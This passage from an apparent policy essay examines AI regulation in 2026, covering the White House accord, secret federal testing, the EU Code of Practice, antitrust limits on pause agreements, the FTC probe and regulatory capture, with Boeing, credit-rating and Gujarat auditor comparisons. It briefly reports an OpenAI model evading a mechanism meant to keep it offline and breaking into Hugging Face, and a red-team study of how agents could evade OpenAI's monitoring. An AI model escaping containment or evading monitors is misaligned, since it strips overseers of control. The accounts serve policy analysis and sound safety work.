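Democrats also disagree. Trahan has accepted a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, while Jacobs and Beyer want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Newsweek also cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. That gives politicians a reason to support some law, but people who want guardrails may not care whether they come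 from Congress or their state.

The emergency power could be awkward for Democrats too, because the FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary, a Trump appointee. The secretary could issue an order even if the department's head of AI security disagreed. Some Democrats may prefer to wait for another president or to give courts a larger role.

State laws remain in force if Congress does nothing. Delay used to help companies that wanted no safety law, but it now helps opponents of preemption, because the companies that want preemption need Congress to act. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets. Labs will soon be following three similar laws, so a national rule will save them less than it would have if the states had diverged. A national rule would become more valuable to them if another state revived the ban on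 dangerous releases that California and New York dropped.

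## Rules written outside legislatures

While Congress argued over preemption, frontier labs accepted duties that no legislature had voted on. Such rules can take effect within weeks, but fewer people get a chance to object, and the consequences of breaking them are often unclear.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026, after a closed-door lunch at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any state official, union or safety group.

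The companies promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists in order:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
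3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This arrangement could get bad news to people with the power to act on it, but it doesn't define what is safe enough. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A lab that planned to test once a year whether its models could help with biological weapons could pass by doing so. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to set the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The fourth layer is also weaker at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and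 can replace the directors who are supposed to check on him.

The accord's signatories already followed several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). For example, OpenAI had a mechanism to keep the model behind the Hugging Face break-in off the internet, but the model got around it.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which mentions later legislation only as something that "may make sense". Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?*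 (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

The companies had access to the president. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump. But Trump opposed new AI rules anyway. He also needed some response before the midterm elections, since 73% of Americans polled in September worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A president captured by the companies would likely agree to a weak accord, but so would one who believed in self-regulation and wanted a signing ceremony.

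### From a planned board to the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of government officials. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

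The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but within days it was announcing duties for the whole industry. In response to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, it told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). On paper this is stricter than any state law, since even New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for reporting.

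The Force cannot fine a company that reports late, but its leaders' agencies can investigate labs or decline to buy from them, so labs have practical reasons to comply. Labs also have little protection if those leaders change their minds, because an announcement lacks the definitions, hearings and appeals that a statute normally provides.

### The testing framework that officials kept private

The government's scheme for testing models before release has more detailed rules, but the public cannot read them. It began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Officials worked out the details over two months and presented them at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to them.

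Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework. The public and much of the industry therefore don't know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. One person familiar with the briefing said only a handful of companies attended.

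Some details have come out through reporters' sources:

- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in nearly finished form.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, and the lab's own employees have limited access to it.

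The June order allows officials to classify the process for deciding which models are covered, a decision made by the director of the National Security Agency. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A lab that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a hostile government could learn what American officials fear most. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the definitions or a lab's right to appeal, which can be published without revealing the tests.

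Reviews of nearly finished products can also miss research prototypes. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the reviewers might never have seen it.

Smaller labs and open-weight developers complain that the framework could shape the market even though they had no say in it. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers a month's delay but may also lose them customers who prefer a model the government has tested. After Europe's privacy law took effect, websites similarly kept the big vendors and dropped smaller ones. The exclusion also means officials would not review the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most.

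Advocates of both stricter and looser AI rules have criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which wants few rules, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan argued that the job belongs in a civilian agency, where the FRONTIER Act would put it.

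Labs also have reasons to doubt that participation is optional. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A lab that refused a voluntary review would have to consider whether officials might use such powers again.

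The leading labs may have shaped the framework to suit themselves, or the government may have imposed it on them. While the text is secret, outsiders can't use Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to tell which happened, because they can't compare the text with what the public needed or what the companies had asked for.

### How Europe wrote its Code of Practice

The European Union drafted its rules for general-purpose models much more openly. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", and leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, joined the process in September 2024. It was led by thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who also wrote the text. They published three drafts before the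 final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

Model developers had more access than most other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that developers got their own workshops with the lead experts. Most other participants sent written comments or voted on questions in large online meetings. Consulting developers closely was practical because they would have to carry out the duties, but it also gave them more chances to explain why a duty was unworkable.

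Because the drafts are public, outsiders can see what changed:

- **Discrimination.** The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most powerful models had to assess. The third made it optional. Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses others, such as risks to fundamental rights.
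- **Copyright.** The third draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data they got from others had been collected against website owners' wishes. The final version dropped this.
- **Outside evaluation.** The final Code still requires independent evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.
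- **Publication.** Developers send their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary, and only where one is needed to deal with the risks.

The first two changes suited the developers, but that doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The experts could have narrowed the list because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler program can discriminate against job applicants. The developers also didn't get everything they wanted, and neither did the US government, which urged the European Commission in April 2025 to abandon the Code.

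Meta refused to sign, and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign either. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which could mean about $6 billion for a company the size of Meta. Because a law backs the Code, it puts far more pressure on companies than the White House accord does.

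### Who wanted to delay the high-risk rules

European companies and governments had more success against the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses. Those rules also depend on a text written outside the legislature, the technical standards that explain how to comply. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to finish the standards in 2025, with company experts doing much of the work. They missed the deadline, so companies could reasonably argue that nobody should have to follow rules without knowing what they required.

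In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, had helped launch the initiative behind their letter. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, declined to sign the letter because he thought it didn't go far enough. The Commission answered that there would be no pause.

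Governments added to the pressure for a delay. Sweden's prime minister called for one in June, and on 18 November France and Germany together asked for the high-risk rules to start a year later. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus the next day, although it must have prepared the proposal well before then. American technology companies and the Trump administration had also been pressing Brussels to loosen its digital rules, so it is hard to say whose lobbying mattered most.

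Unlike the Code, the Omnibus went through the European Parliament and the member governments. It entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months, and by 12 months for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

The main winners were therefore companies that build AI into their products or use it to make decisions about people, rather than frontier labs. A theory of capture that covers only labs would leave them out. France and Germany also wanted a delay because they hoped to protect their manufacturers and catch up with the United States in AI.

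More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes to digital law, arguing that it would weaken people's rights. The Commission had a reasonable case for the delay, because starting the duties without standards could have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection. It had proposed to start them once the standards were ready, with the new dates only as a final deadline. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But applicants rejected by faulty hiring software must now wait until December 2027 for these protections, even if the standards are finished early.

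### Labs that want to slow down together

American labs have meanwhile been discussing a limit on how fast they develop AI, a rule that no government has proposed. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the development of AI that automates AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

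The statement came from employees, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past a limit, and the limits would change over time. Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a text N words long, its perplexity is

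exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and one that gave each a one-in-five chance would score 5. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid labs from going below a certain score without the required safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A lab could then keep making its models better at hacking, for example, without making them much better at predicting the next word.

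Limits of this kind would probably restrict the leading labs first and give the others time to catch up, so the limits don't look like an attempt to keep out competitors. The choice of what to measure still matters commercially. A limit on perplexity would be less restrictive for a lab that gets more of its progress from reinforcement learning, and each lab knows far more about its own methods than outsiders do.

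### When an agreement to pause breaks antitrust law

A lab that pauses alone falls behind the others, so each lab keeps going even if all of them would prefer to stop. This is Olson's collective action problem again, but companies that want to limit production to raise profits have the same problem.

Suppose two labs each earn $20 billion a year, and training the next model costs each of them $10 billion. If both train it, neither gains customers and each is left with $10 billion. If both pause, each keeps its $20 billion. But a lab that trains alone takes $15 billion of business from the other and ends up with $25 billion, leaving the other with $5 billion. Each lab does better by training, whatever the other does, though both would be richer if they both paused. Even if AI posed no danger, a joint pause would save each lab $10 billion and leave their customers without a better product.

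Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a promise by competing labs to stop developing and releasing models could easily count as a limit on output.

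The risk depends on the pause's design. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to stop when a model fails a safety test | High |
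| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop if one lab's model fails | Uncertain; easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Labs would want a pause to include firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. These clauses would make the pause work, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are all evidence of an agreement.

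Safety might not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding led to dangerous buildings, and called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to labs that agreed to a pause to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the potential victims are not their customers. But private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause, so a cautious company lawyer may advise against joining one.

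Companies face much less antitrust risk when they ask for a law together than when they make a private deal. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when companies lobby for a rule that would hurt their competitors. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for government action, so it carries little risk. But in a 1940 price-fixing case, the Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Trump's signature on the September accord therefore wouldn't protect the labs if they used their regular meetings on safety standards to agree on release dates.

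Courts and regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay installing it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed in technical meetings not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI labs that met to set a minimum safety standard could similarly agree not to exceed it.

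A genuine safety pause should begin when a model fails a published test and end when labs have fixed the problem. It should apply only to dangerous abilities, not to prices, and someone who doesn't profit from the decision should decide when to stop or restart. A pause would look more like a cartel if it had no test, no end date and an exemption for the leading lab's latest model.

Congress could draw this distinction in law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending a statute on joint research that excludes agreements to limit output. The amendment would allow temporary limits that are tied to a specific danger and open to review. The Justice Department and the FTC could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They have opened a public inquiry on the subject. Ferguson, then an ordinary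 commissioner, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But he has since accused AI companies of frightening Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, so he may not be eager to help the largest labs coordinate.

### The FTC investigation

Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can also set safety standards by enforcing existing laws. On 30 September, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation had begun that summer, so the accord did not prompt it. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi reported that the agency also plans to make top executives testify.

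The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Neither definition mentions AI, so the FTC would have to argue that the definitions cover, for example, advertising a model as safe while ignoring internal warnings about it.

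The FTC could give the White House accord some legal force. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls, and no auditor does, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. The FTC would find it harder to punish a company that kept a vague promise badly.

The FTC has written rules for an industry in this way before. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, describes how the agency's settlements with individual companies became the country's main body of privacy rules, because other companies' lawyers studied them to learn what the agency expected. Such settlements often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 settlement.

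A similar settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore impose the outside audits that legislators removed from the California and New York bills. The agency and the company would negotiate it in private, and the public would normally have 30 days to comment on the result. The settlement would legally bind only the company that signed it, so one lab could face two decades of audits while a competitor with the same practices faced none.

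In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel chain for poor data security although no specific rule covered it. In 2018 another threw out an FTC order against a medical laboratory because the order demanded "reasonable" security without explaining what that meant. An FTC order for "reasonable" AI safety would have the same problem. The FTC's powers also fit harms to consumers better than other dangers. A chatbot that harms a child after its maker advertised it as safe is a fairly ordinary consumer case, but a model that escapes during an internal test may harm no customer.

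Politics could affect which companies the FTC pursues. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson now helps lead a presidential task force on the same companies he is investigating. The public record doesn't show that the White House chose the targets, and the summer's break-ins would have justified an investigation under any president. The terms of a settlement would be better evidence of political influence. If the FTC demanded much more from Anthropic, which has often clashed with the administration, than from OpenAI, whose president is one of Trump's largest donors, it would have to point to a difference in their conduct to justify this.

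## What makes regulators and auditors depend on the companies they oversee

The FTC had to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic because the two companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. Everyone who enforces a safety rule has this problem. Legislators don't need to visit a lab to require tests for biological risks, but an auditor needs the lab's cooperation to find out whether the tests were any good. A rule can therefore lose much of its force after it passes, even if its text stays the same.

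### How companies influence their overseers

A company decides what to show a regulator, and when. Dickinson lists this information advantage among the reasons AI is especially prone to capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that businesses can also overwhelm an agency with technical material that only well-funded participants have time to dispute, which she called "information capture".

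If an overseer relies on voluntary access and publishes an embarrassing finding, the company may share less with it the following year. Both sides may therefore prefer a report with milder criticism.

Regulators also struggle to recruit specialists, partly because the private sector pays more, according to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Officials who hope for one of those private-sector jobs may go easy on a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because this demonstrated their skill. An official's job move is therefore a reason to examine their past decisions, but it doesn't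 prove that those decisions were lenient.

Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture. He argued that officials more readily accept the views of people they identify with, who have higher status or whom they know socially. His main example was American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when many officials shared the banks' faith in new financial products. Cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a bank may have heard a good argument.

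Regulators can also depend on the companies they oversee for funding. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue from 2003 to 2008, and a bank could stop paying the agency by switching to a charter with a different regulator. A Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual over five years, but that their superiors rarely forced the bank to fix them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

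### What the AI studies can prove

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* is an early study based on 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry was influencing American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management in 9. The high status that companies enjoy among officials, one of Kwak's channels, came up in 7. Even so, most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

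The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. The researchers found the experts through searches, lists and referrals, and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviews can uncover private pressure that leaves no written record. But the figure of 15 out of 17 counts the experts who believed in a channel, and is weak evidence of how much policy changed because of it. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to define the public interest, a step that Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

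Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted corporate influence into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Most of the common mechanisms involved shaping public debate or evading existing laws, and the most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected while discussing capture, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, since reporters seldom hear about private meetings.

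Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which corrects mistakes but doesn't show that another team would reach the same answers.

A mechanism can also be present without capture. A chief executive who complains that a rule is unfair counts as "playing victim" even if no official listens. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show what effect the mechanisms had on regulation, yet they also call the extent of capture an emergency. Their list is more useful as a guide to where investigators should look than as proof of capture.

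*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses. Businesses should have cited more sources than the other groups if they were swamping officials with technical evidence, as Wagner feared.

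Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, in which an organisation cites its own work. They included 10 businesses, but also 13 civil society groups and nine universities.

This is fairly good evidence that businesses were not overwhelming regulators through public comments. It doesn't cover what a lab tells officials in meetings or withholds from them. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its data, and could not test whether any citation changed a rule. Investigators of plane crashes and financial crises have been able to learn more because they could make companies hand over internal emails and test results.

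### Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a new control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf. The FAA had relied on this practice for decades, and flying had become much safer in that time. The agency could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. Under the older arrangement, however, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, who reported to the agency. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these engineers, while about 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

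In September 2020, a House of Representatives committee published its investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA at the company knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

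Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

An honest and independent FAA could also have missed what Boeing hid, so Boeing's deception doesn't prove that it had captured the agency. The committee's other findings fit capture better, because FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on several safety questions, including the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

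Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. Boeing still pays its employees who do this work. The internal safety teams in the White House AI accord have less protection because no official approves their members.

### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. One likely reason was that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating manual that only one of them had bought.

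Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than those of Standard & Poor's. When Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

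The temptation grew when banks began to bundle home loans into securities. A few banks supplied much of the business, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Payment by issuers was one reason the ratings were too high. Another was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, as did many investors who had their own money at stake.

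In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to let a board choose which agency first rated each new security of this kind. Banks would still have paid for the rating but no longer chosen the agency. Opponents argued that guaranteed work would make agencies lazy and that investors would treat the board's choice as a government endorsement. The board could have answered the first objection by giving more work to agencies whose ratings proved accurate.

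The final Dodd-Frank law instead told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion in May 2013 and never adopted the proposal. The proposal had won easily while the public was angry about the crisis and faded once attention moved on, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict. But the timing alone doesn't show that the agencies or the banks defeated it.

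### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody knows how well assigned credit ratings would have worked, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan have tested the same idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the trial. Gujarat already required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next year.

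The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the economists changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of careful work.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
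- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors had chosen numbers that would let the factory pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories that couldn't choose or dismiss them.

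Emissions from the factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The biggest reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations.

This is much stronger evidence than a case study, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But the economists tested the changes as a package, so the results don't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements. The trial also depended on a regulator willing to act on an honest report.

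Increasing inspections alone achieved less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, describes another experiment in Gujarat that roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution barely fell. Officials were already good at targeting the worst polluters, so most of the extra inspections went to other factories.

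### Who can dismiss an AI auditor?

The Illinois audit law, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act would all let a lab choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a lab and expects to keep the contract for ten years unless it reports a failure. Reporting one in the first year would cost it $18 million in future fees. If a lenient report had a 5% chance of being exposed, leniency would be more profitable on average unless exposure cost the auditor more than $360 million. An auditor whose contract didn't depend on its findings wouldn't risk losing those fees by reporting a failure. Most auditors also care about doing honest work, but that evidently didn't prevent lenient reports in Gujarat.

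METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has a different weakness. It relies on donations and has traditionally refused payment from labs for its evaluations, so a harsh report costs it no fees. But it can see inside a lab only if the lab lets it in. Its reviews in the autumn of 2026 had very different terms:

| Subject and date of publication | What the reviewers could see | What the public could see |
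|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | The full review; Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, 22 October | Code, monitor settings and internal documents; about a dozen staff interviews | A summary; the 61-page report went to OpenAI |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | The main conclusions; Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

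In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, which they attributed mainly to its models' limited abilities. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did, so someone who read only that version would have got too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

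Anthropic's right to veto the review could have influenced it without ever being used, because reviewers who know about a veto may soften their words in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter any conclusion.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic itself chose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

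Greater access did not mean that the public learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions except where noted.

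One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, had three weeks to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided that monitoring. OpenAI has since told METR that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked, according to *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Unlike a regulator, which could order a second visit, METR can return only if OpenAI invites it.

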